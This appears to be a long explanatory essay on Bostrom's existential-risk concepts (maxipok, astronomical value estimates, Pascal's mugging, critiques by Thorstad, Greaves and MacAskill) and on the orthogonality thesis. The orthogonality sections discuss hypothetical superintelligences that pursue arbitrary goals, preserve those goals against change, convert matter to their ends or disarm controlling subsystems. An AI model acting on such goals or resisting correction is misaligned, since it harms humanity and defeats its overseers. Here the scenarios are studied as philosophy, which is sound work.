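The grid grew over the next decade. Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) reproduces a version from a 2008 book in which existential risks are both "transgenerational" in scope and terminal. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has five levels of scope, from personal to "pan-generational" (affecting all or almost all future generations), and three of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. The third dimension is probability, meaning how likely a disaster is on the most reasonable reading of current evidence, so an empty cave is risky if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there.

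Bostrom also changed the wording of the definition in 2013, specifying that the extinction has to be *premature* and that the lost potential has to be for *desirable* development. "Premature" excludes the death of a civilization that has lasted until the universe runs down, and "desirable" makes it plain that the definition includes a value judgment.

In 2002 Bostrom measured failure against "posthumanity", a society of people with greatly enhanced minds and bodies. In 2013 he replaced it with technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Someone with no wish to become posthuman can accept the newer standard more easily, but the two differ less than they appear to, because a mature civilization would be able to re-engineer human biology and build sentient machines, whether or not it chose to.

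### Four ways to lose the future

The 2002 paper named its categories bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, partly after a poem by T. S. Eliot. The 2013 classes have plainer names and only roughly match the old ones.

| Class | What happens | Nearest 2002 term |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
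| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Shriek, some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Some whimpers |

All four classes have difficult cases. In one case of extinction, a pandemic kills every human being and another intelligent species evolves ten million years later. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even a fairly benign one, and warns that a replacement might never evolve or might lack the qualities people have reason to value. But he also defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life. Taken literally, that definition includes the new species, so humanity would have returned after ten million years.

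Permanent stagnation includes some futures that many people would choose. If a billion healthy, free and contented people stopped developing new technology and lived that way for a billion years, until the sun made Earth uninhabitable, their future would count as an existential catastrophe because they never reached technological maturity. The more obviously bad forms are a collapse without recovery and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Bostrom finds the cycle hard to explain, because its cause would have to destroy civilization every time without ever driving humanity extinct.

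In Bostrom's main example of flawed realization, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but its builders have made it without consciousness. The future is wealthy and capable, with arguably nobody there to enjoy it. The case becomes difficult if nobody knows whether the machines are conscious. Bostrom's answer to moral doubt is that we have reason to avoid something that might be bad and certainly is not good. That principle isn't enough here because the machines might be conscious and very happy, so one would have to weigh the two possibilities.

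Suppose that a mature civilization flourishes for a million years, then splits into factions that waste its resources in a war. If the split was bound to follow from how the civilization began, this is flawed realization, because the good years were only brief. If the split was bad luck, it is subsequent ruination. People living through the good years might not be able to tell which case they were in. The distinction matters in practice because Bostrom thinks that people today can do nothing about subsequent ruination except help their descendants start well.

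### Machine intelligence in the two papers

In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden extinction, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. He also recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

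The 2013 article lists machine intelligence beside advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as a likely source of existential risk. It also describes a protective role for machines, because a mature civilization would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, and so could foresee dangers better. The article gives readers concerned about AI a way to measure the stakes, but it does not argue that a machine would acquire harmful goals. Bostrom had made that argument separately, in "The Superintelligent Will".

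### How much is there to lose?

Bostrom borrows Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the latter is greater. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more, but the second would also end a history that might have lasted a billion years.

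The article gives three estimates of what would be lost:

- **People on Earth.** A billion people living here for a billion years make 10¹⁸ life-years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each.
- **Biological humans in space.** If one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years, the reachable universe could hold 10³⁴ life-years. That implies about 10¹⁶ such planets and 10³² lives.
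- **Emulated minds.** With the 2003 article's figures for a star's computing power and a brain's needs (10¹⁷ operations per second), and stars that last five billion years, the total is around 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives.

He then says that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. This agrees with the first estimate, since a millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives.

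The calculation for emulated minds is wrong, however. He gives the 10⁵² estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct and supposes that someone reduces existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

1. A 1 percent chance of 10⁵² lives is worth 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
2. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
3. The reduction is therefore worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

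The article says the reduction in risk is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too small. It also wrongly equates 10⁵⁴ life-years with 10⁷¹ computer operations. The calculation seems to multiply years by 10¹⁷ operations per second without converting the years to seconds. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the figure should be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁸.

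Both errors understate his case. A mistake by a factor of ten billion would ruin most calculations, but here it doesn't change the conclusion. Supporters can take that as a sign that the argument is robust, though a skeptic may reasonably wonder what evidence could count against an argument that tolerates errors this large.

### Maxipok

From these numbers Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He recommends a rule of thumb, which he had first stated in 2002:

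**Maxipok:** maximize the probability of an OK outcome, where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe.

He describes it as "at best" a rule of thumb, since preventing catastrophe is not the only moral aim. It is meant to help people set priorities. He writes that altruism is scarce and that people waste much of it on projects that mainly make them feel good.

Maxipok sounds like maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, but the two can recommend opposite actions. Suppose a government can fund either pandemic defenses or an enormous party. Physicists cannot entirely rule out that a change in the vacuum, triggered long ago in a distant galaxy, will destroy Earth tomorrow. That is the worst case under either policy, and if it happens, the party will have been the better choice. Maximin therefore recommends the party, however unlikely the disaster is.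 Maxipok recommends the defenses because they improve the odds of survival.

Bostrom expects governments and markets to spend too little on such defenses. A country that makes the world safer pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. Even a world government would capture only the benefit to people now living. Future people would gladly pay for more protection, but they have no way to.

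The rule could also justify drastic measures. In 2002 Bostrom considered a state that refuses to join controls on a technology likely to destroy the biosphere. If persuasion failed, he thought, other states would have to use force, because the need to prevent human extinction would override the usual prohibition on violating sovereignty. The 2013 article gives more weight to the danger that governments could use speculative risks to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and the loss of civil liberties, which might increase existential risk.

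### When nobody knows what is valuable

The case so far depends on adding up lives, but Bostrom also has an argument for people who are unsure what makes a future good. If we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should keep open the possibility of discovering them and acting on what we find. That requires descendants with better judgment, better coordination, greater resources and uncorrupted values. Extinction and permanent stagnation would rule this out, and a hasty choice of utopia might too. If a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, choosing one that only looked best would be an existential risk.

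This changes what Bostrom means by sustainability. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair, burning fuel that will soon run out. A rocket can stay on its launch pad for years or drift through space almost indefinitely, but in midair, using just enough fuel to hover would only delay a crash. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity should likewise look for a path that leads to safety instead of trying to make its present condition last. The analogy doesn't show how fast humanity should move. He says that the safest path for humanity, unlike the best fuel rate for a rocket, is an unsolved problem, and that some technologies may be fatal if they arrive before people have the wisdom and coordination to handle them.

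The argument also assumes that wiser descendants would use their options well, but a powerful ruler might learn what is good and not care. Bostrom partly allows for this by asking for uncorrupted values as well as intelligence, but then keeping the future open is worth less to anyone who doubts that those values will survive. In a note he adds that humanity should ideally keep the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that long deliberation showed this to be best.

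Other moral views partly support Nick Bostrom's case for preventing existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams thought that people owe loyalty to humanity's future as a vast shared project, which extinction would end. Preventing extinction could also be a duty to ancestors, or something most people would choose after careful discussion. These reasons imply that existential catastrophe would be very bad, but not that preventing it outweighs everything else. James Lenman, a philosopher Bostrom cites, held that it hardly matters when humankind goes extinct, provided it isn't too soon.

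### Pascal and the mugger

Bostrom himself had shown four years earlier that an argument that multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous values can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises a reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger both has the powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return, so the expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

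The calculation with emulated minds multiplies a 1 percent chance that the estimate is right by a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰. The result is 10⁻²², a million times smaller than the chance Pascal gives the mugger. In a note to the 2013 article, Bostrom acknowledges unresolved problems with extremely small chances and says he will not discuss them there.

The two cases differ in that the mugger can name any reward he likes, while the estimates of future lives have some basis in physics. One can also answer the mugger that refusing him might bring other strange and equally unlikely rewards. But a similar difficulty applies to small reductions in existential risk, because an action that might reduce the risk by 10⁻²⁰ might also increase it by as much, and nobody could measure the difference.

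Ignoring small chances also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9 percent, then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the reward by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so the person will almost certainly die that night.

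There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept at least one of them:

- **Reckless:** accept a tiny chance of something enormous in place of a sure thing, however good the sure thing is.
- **Timid:** at some point, turn down a vastly greater reward to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- **Non-transitive:** hold that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first.

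Bostrom's calculation is reckless in this sense. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends that choice, which philosophers call fanaticism, by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Someone who avoids fanaticism must refuse some very attractive trades. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let minute differences in probability change their choice completely. Their ranking may depend on remote events that nobody can affect. For example, if extra happiness counts for less the more of it there has been, they need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. They must often decline to rank two gambles even though they know how they would rank them if they learned more.

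The conclusion is still hard to accept in an ordinary choice. In *Summary*, a digest of Wilkinson's paper, Harris imagines someone with £1,500 to donate. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life. The other hopes to run morally valuable minds on computers indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. If the possible value is large enough, the fanatic gives the money to the second charity.

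In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post prompted by Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is a sensible way to treat the mugger, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide how large values must be before the theory fails.

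Much of the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. A government program that achieved this would be very valuable on almost any theory. Pascal's mugging is a problem for Bostrom's stronger suggestion that even the tiniest reduction in risk might be worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

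### If the danger never goes away

The estimate of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity will survive for a billion years once it is past the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in "High risk, low reward", which Harris (2023) condensed in *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center. If the danger continues, surviving this century only means facing it again in the next.

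A simple model shows how much this matters. Let v be the value of each century humanity survives, and r the probability of extinction in each century.

1. The first century is worth (1 − r)v on average, the second (1 − r)²v, and so on. The whole future adds up to v(1 − r) ÷ r.
2. If humanity is certain to survive the first century, the total becomes v ÷ r.
3. The difference is v ÷ r − v(1 − r) ÷ r = v.

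Removing all the risk this century is therefore worth exactly one century, whatever r is. A high r means more danger to remove, but it also means humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Someone who thinks the world is permanently dangerous has less reason to prioritize reducing existential risk than they might expect.

With a billion people alive at a time, as in Bostrom's estimate for Earth, this is what a millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk would be worth:

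| Extinction risk in each later century | Lives expected if humanity survives this one | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10⁹ | 50 lives |
| 1% | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10¹³ | 100,000 lives |
| 1 in a million | about 10¹⁵ | 10 million lives |
| none for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

Only the bottom row gives Bostrom's answer. His article cites a British government review of climate economics that assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year. If that rate never fell, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years, or 10¹⁰ lives with a population of one billion.

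Thorstad also thinks that such calculations confuse the risk in one period with the risk over the whole future. If someone reduced the total risk over a billion years by one in 10⁸, humanity's chance of lasting that long would have to be at least one in 10⁸. At a constant rate, that means less than two chances in a million of extinction per century, which no modest program run today could bring about. He questions the population figures too, since people may not have as many children as the available resources would allow.

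The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall very low and stay there. *Charting the precipice*, an essay on the priorities of people concerned about AI, describes a common version of this view, in which AI with the right goals would deal with the other existential threats and let civilization spread beyond Earth. In 2013 Bostrom gave similar reasons to expect safety after technological maturity: a disaster on one planet could not kill everyone, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers would anticipate dangers. He also said that anyone calculating the value of a reduction in risk has to estimate the chance of later ruin, but he left that estimate out of his own calculation. The astronomical figures therefore depend on a forecast that risk will fall by a factor of thousands or millions and stay low,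 and the evidence for that forecast is far weaker than the evidence that the universe is large.

### Repairs to the definition

Other philosophers accepted the aim but revised the definition of existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, its potential was not permanently destroyed, so the takeover was not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Yet people would have had the same reasons to prevent the takeover whether or not humanity later escaped. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

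Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover, and a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing. If the takeover leaves a 1 percent chance of escape, it reduces the expected value to 1, so it counts as a catastrophe whatever happens later. If the regime then closes off the escape, that is a second catastrophe, because all the remaining expected value is lost. A successful escape would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, a large gain in expected value. They suggest that the origin of life on Earth was one.

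Expected value depends on probabilities, so the new definition raises the question of whose probabilities to use. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If the catastrophe is a fall in the value people should expect given their evidence, it seems to happen when the subjects learn the truth, even though learning it changes nothing about their prospects. Greaves would count only what an event causes, not what it reveals, so the catastrophe happens when the dictators take permanent control.

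Greaves concludes that "potential" is usable only if it means roughly the same as expected value. If it meant the best future still possible, hardly anything would destroy it, because some minute chance of recovery nearly always remains. But the new definition no longer requires the loss to be permanent. In another of her cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of value is temporary but could be as large as in extinction. She suggests that one might add permanence back to the definition, because in practice the cases people worry about are permanent.

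### Are all acceptable outcomes equally good?

Maxipok treats all outcomes that avoid catastrophe alike. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that this can lead to bad choices. In their main example, terrorists could soon have weapons capable of killing everyone, and governments can remove a 1 percent risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. That government would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Under maxipok, governments should still form it, because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

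They separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript b stands for doing nothing in particular, and x for the action under consideration. The gain from the action is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from greater safety, and the second is the gain from a better future given survival. For the world government, these terms are (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, a net loss of 4. Maxipok is based only on the first term.

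That would be reasonable if nearly all futures were either excellent or close to worthless, because the second term would then hardly vary. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three reasons for believing it. The first is that any civilization that passes some moral threshold might develop toward the best one, though a dictator might never care about morality, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change their mind. The second is that value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would approach. Suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, though, so some futures could still be much worse than others. The third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that all other uses would be worth almost nothing by comparison. They are undecided about the third reason, but point out that different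 groups may divide up space, and if half of them used their share in the best way, the future would have half its possible value.

They also think people can influence which of these futures comes about. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of space could last. They therefore want altruists to work on the rights of digital minds, the governance of space and the distribution of power, as well as preventing catastrophe.

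Bostrom never claimed that maxipok always holds, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. The rule fails less often when the risk is higher. If the chance of extinction in the world government example were 10 percent instead of 1, refusing would have an expected value of 90 and accepting 95, so maxipok would give the right answer. Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this century as typical (some came from an informal survey by his own institute). At that level, a policy that removed all the risk could be worth adopting even if it made the future considerably worse. The rule is least reliable when the risk is already low or when, as in most real choices, a policy barely reduces it.

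Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a more basic objection about who decides what counts as a loss. Their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" argues that the leading approach to existential risk combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong focus on the distant future, a set of views few people hold. The objection fits some of the four classes better than others. Nearly everyone opposes human extinction, but only someone who values technological maturity very highly would see a billion contented years on Earth as a comparable disaster. Bostrom had suggested that most people would favor reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. Cremer and Kemp want that deliberation to happen, and they want a much wider range of people to decide which futures to avoid and what risks to accept in avoiding them.

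## The orthogonality thesis: why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still have pointless or harmful goals, so nobody should leave the choice among futures to a superintelligence and count on it to work out what is right and then do it.

He first warns against judging all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably share some of our motives, such as avoiding injury, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not share any of them. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as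 many paperclips as possible.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where each point is a possible agent. In other words, he writes, "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal".

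He uses "in principle" to mean that the pairing is logically possible. A superintelligence that cares only about paperclips involves no contradiction, but it doesn't follow that anyone could build one or would want to.

"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. It might also lack the processing power to connect the goal to its decisions, in which case it is doubtful that it has the goal at all. A highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions offer little reassurance about highly intelligent minds with bad goals, because they mostly rule out simple minds with complicated goals.

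The orthogonality thesis depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses it for skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A navigation app has a little of this skill. It finds the quickest route to a hospital for an ambulance driver or to a bank for a robber, and a better app would help both of them more. If intelligence also included good judgment about which goals are worth having, no intelligent agent could have worthless goals, and the thesis would be false by definition. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, compares this with a difference between economists and philosophers. Economists would call a person who longs to count blades of grass rational, as long as that person's preferences are consistent, while philosophers sometimes would not. Bostrom is closer to the economists but also requires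 great skill at getting what one wants.

Bostrom defends this narrow definition of intelligence, which could be criticized for making the thesis trivial, by arguing that this kind of intelligence is the most relevant to predicting what a machine would do. A machine that plans very well could change the world whether or not a philosopher would call it rational.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show that someone can plan well without wanting sensible things. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on any other day he would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest ache on Wednesday, and he has no further reason for this preference.

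Suppose it is Monday, and he can have an operation on Tuesday without anesthetic or on Wednesday with it. The Wednesday operation would leave him slightly sore, but he chooses Tuesday. He knows exactly how much it will hurt and that he will be desperate to cancel by Tuesday morning, so he pays a large deposit to commit himself. His predictions are correct and his plan works.

Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man may be irrational without being unintelligent. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent who understood them, a superb planner might lack whatever faculty people need to understand them. The example makes it believable that an otherwise normal man could have one odd preference. It is harder to say whether an agent could lack all moral sense and still understand people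 well enough to outwit them, and later critics focused on that question.

### If Hume was wrong about motivation

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act supports the thesis. Believing that the kitchen is on fire makes you run only because you don't want to burn. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every truth, including any moral truths, and keep its original goals. His view counters the objection that greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, some of which are motivating in themselves.

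Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

- An agent might have standing desires so strong that they override any motives its beliefs produce.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a powerful planning system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

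According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, a committed moral realist (someone who thinks there are objective moral facts) would deny that desires can override moral beliefs and say that moral beliefs override desires. The post treats the possibility that an intelligent agent lacks those moral beliefs as harder to refute, because an agent can be good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about everything.

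However, that possibility fits awkwardly with the usual definition of superintelligence. A mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest should presumably be good at ethics too, unless ethics is one of the few exceptions that "virtually" allows. The overriding desire seems the better defense, because it allows a machine to understand ethics perfectly well and still want paperclips more.

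### Possible, easy or likely

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible, that engineers could easily build any pairing they wanted, and that the systems people build will have arbitrary goals. A deck of cards shows the difference. The cards could be in any order, but anyone who wants a particular order has to arrange them, and a new deck usually comes sorted.

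Bostrom claims only that these pairings of intelligence and goals are possible. In a footnote, he says this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. He applies this both to arbitrary goals and to goals that respect human beings. Elsewhere in the article, he says it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

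He doesn't expect the goals of real systems to be random either. If the designers are competent, their machine will pursue the goal they gave it. If they make it by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. One can also predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its final goal, because many different goals require the same intermediate steps.

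The thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't give a probability of disaster. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it in this modest way. Training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power, so its builders shouldn't be extremely confident beforehand about what it will pursue. People seem to need this warning, since participants in the studies reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* tended to infer from a machine's intelligence that it was also morally competent and morally motivated.

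### Armstrong's longer defense

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong published a fuller defense, *General Purpose Intelligence*, in 2013. Armstrong begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes two kinds of goals. Some refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. Others are too complicated to use, since an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is would get little done.

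He also drops the idea that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary freely over time, and asks only which agents can exist. Since a clever agent can always be made stupider, he has to show that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. For agents that humans could build, he says his arguments make this more likely but do not prove it, and he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals.

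Armstrong begins with agents that exist only in theory, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines asking something like it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible has to say that even this designer would fail, and that a strongly motivated human society with vast resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail too.

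Armstrong next considers machines about as capable as people. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. A digital copy of a person would share that person's goals, and further training could push them to extremes. Armstrong also suggests building a threat into the program. People with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Similarly, one part of an AI could measure progress toward some goal and punish or erase the rest if progress stopped. This is less convincing than the digital copy, because the threatened part's only goal may still be survival, which would give it a strong reason to disarm the other part.

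Armstrong argues against the view that all superhuman machines would converge on a small set of goals, perhaps moral ones. Designers usually have their own goals and would try to stop a machine from drifting away from them. If the convergence view were true, all of these designers would fail, even those who foresaw the drift and did everything they could to prevent it. He admits that this argument is weaker against the view that only some kinds of goals are impossible for such machines.

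His best argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world:

1. Suppose someone builds an Oracle.
2. Connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips.
3. The AI asks what each of its possible actions would lead to, and chooses the one that produces the most paperclips.
4. Together, the two are a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips.

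Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could ever build an Oracle. But every superintelligence needs to predict the results of its own actions, and it is hard to see why this ability would disappear when used for a different purpose. A critic might answer that the Oracle would understand the purpose of the questions and refuse to help, but would then have to explain why nobody could build a system that makes the same predictions without having a conscience.

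Armstrong thinks AI designers should treat the thesis mainly as a warning that a machine will not have good goals just because it is intelligent. Designers will have to work to give it good goals.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The evidence from the behavior of clever people is mixed. Armstrong notes that great scientists have included the vindictive Isaac Newton and a few who did real evil, such as Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a bomber. The philosopher Leonard Dung, summarizing his own work, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's opposite observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. If moral insight is part of intelligence in the everyday sense, we might expect a superintelligence to have a great deal of it.

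Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this thought into an objection. They set out the usual case for catastrophe in three lines:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any goal can accompany any level of intelligence.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, which humans have, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow because the word changes meaning between the premises.

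Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is instrumental intelligence, they ask why a machine that only pursues given goals would be dangerous. Programs already play the board game Go far better than any person and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go machine would have to see that someone might switch it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with that wider view could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war.

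If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals, change them and act on the change, so a mind that far surpasses people should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon still expect that highly capable instrumental systems could do great damage, and they add that their own reasoning may be mistaken.

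Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligence could think about its final goal. But to decide whether to change it, the machine would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximizer that considered protecting ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, so in most situations it would keep the one it has.

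In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximizer would give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

Häggström also explains why a Go machine might never reach certain moral conclusions. An agent can consider a statement without being able to conclude that it is true, and greater intelligence can make that conclusion harder to reach. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins, it can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, and correctly reject it.

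Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), says that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no interest in following them. Dung's example of why an agent would keep its goal is a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team, so wanting his team to win gives him a reason to keep wanting it.

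People sometimes change their deepest goals, which makes this picture look too rigid. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. Alternatively, humans and machines may differ in this respect.

These replies refute the charge that the argument is invalid, because a machine can question a goal without having a reason to drop it. Müller and Cannon considered a machine that knows what is right and isn't moved by it, but they thought that anyone relying on this possibility would have to defend it separately, and Häggström and Dung supply much of that defense.

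The replies are less secure as predictions because they assume a machine with one clear final goal by which it judges everything, including changes to itself. Häggström suspects that human flexibility is partly confusion about what our goals are, but a machine could be confused too. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a superintelligence might let its goals change, but their argument gives no reason to expect the new goals to be better.

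### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

A machine could escape from judging its goals by its goals if there were an objective morality to judge them by. Häggström points out that this would take three things together:

- **Moral realism:** there are objective moral truths.
- **Moral knowledge:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- **Moral internalism:** any such agent that knows them will act on them.

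He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward realism. About 41 percent favored internalism, and 45 percent favored externalism, the opposite view that a person can know what is right without being motivated to do it. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27 percent (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

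Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the Tall Order requires. Some say only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Others allow that stronger motives can override the moral one. A superintelligence might not meet the first group's condition, or it might have the moral motive but act on a stronger one.

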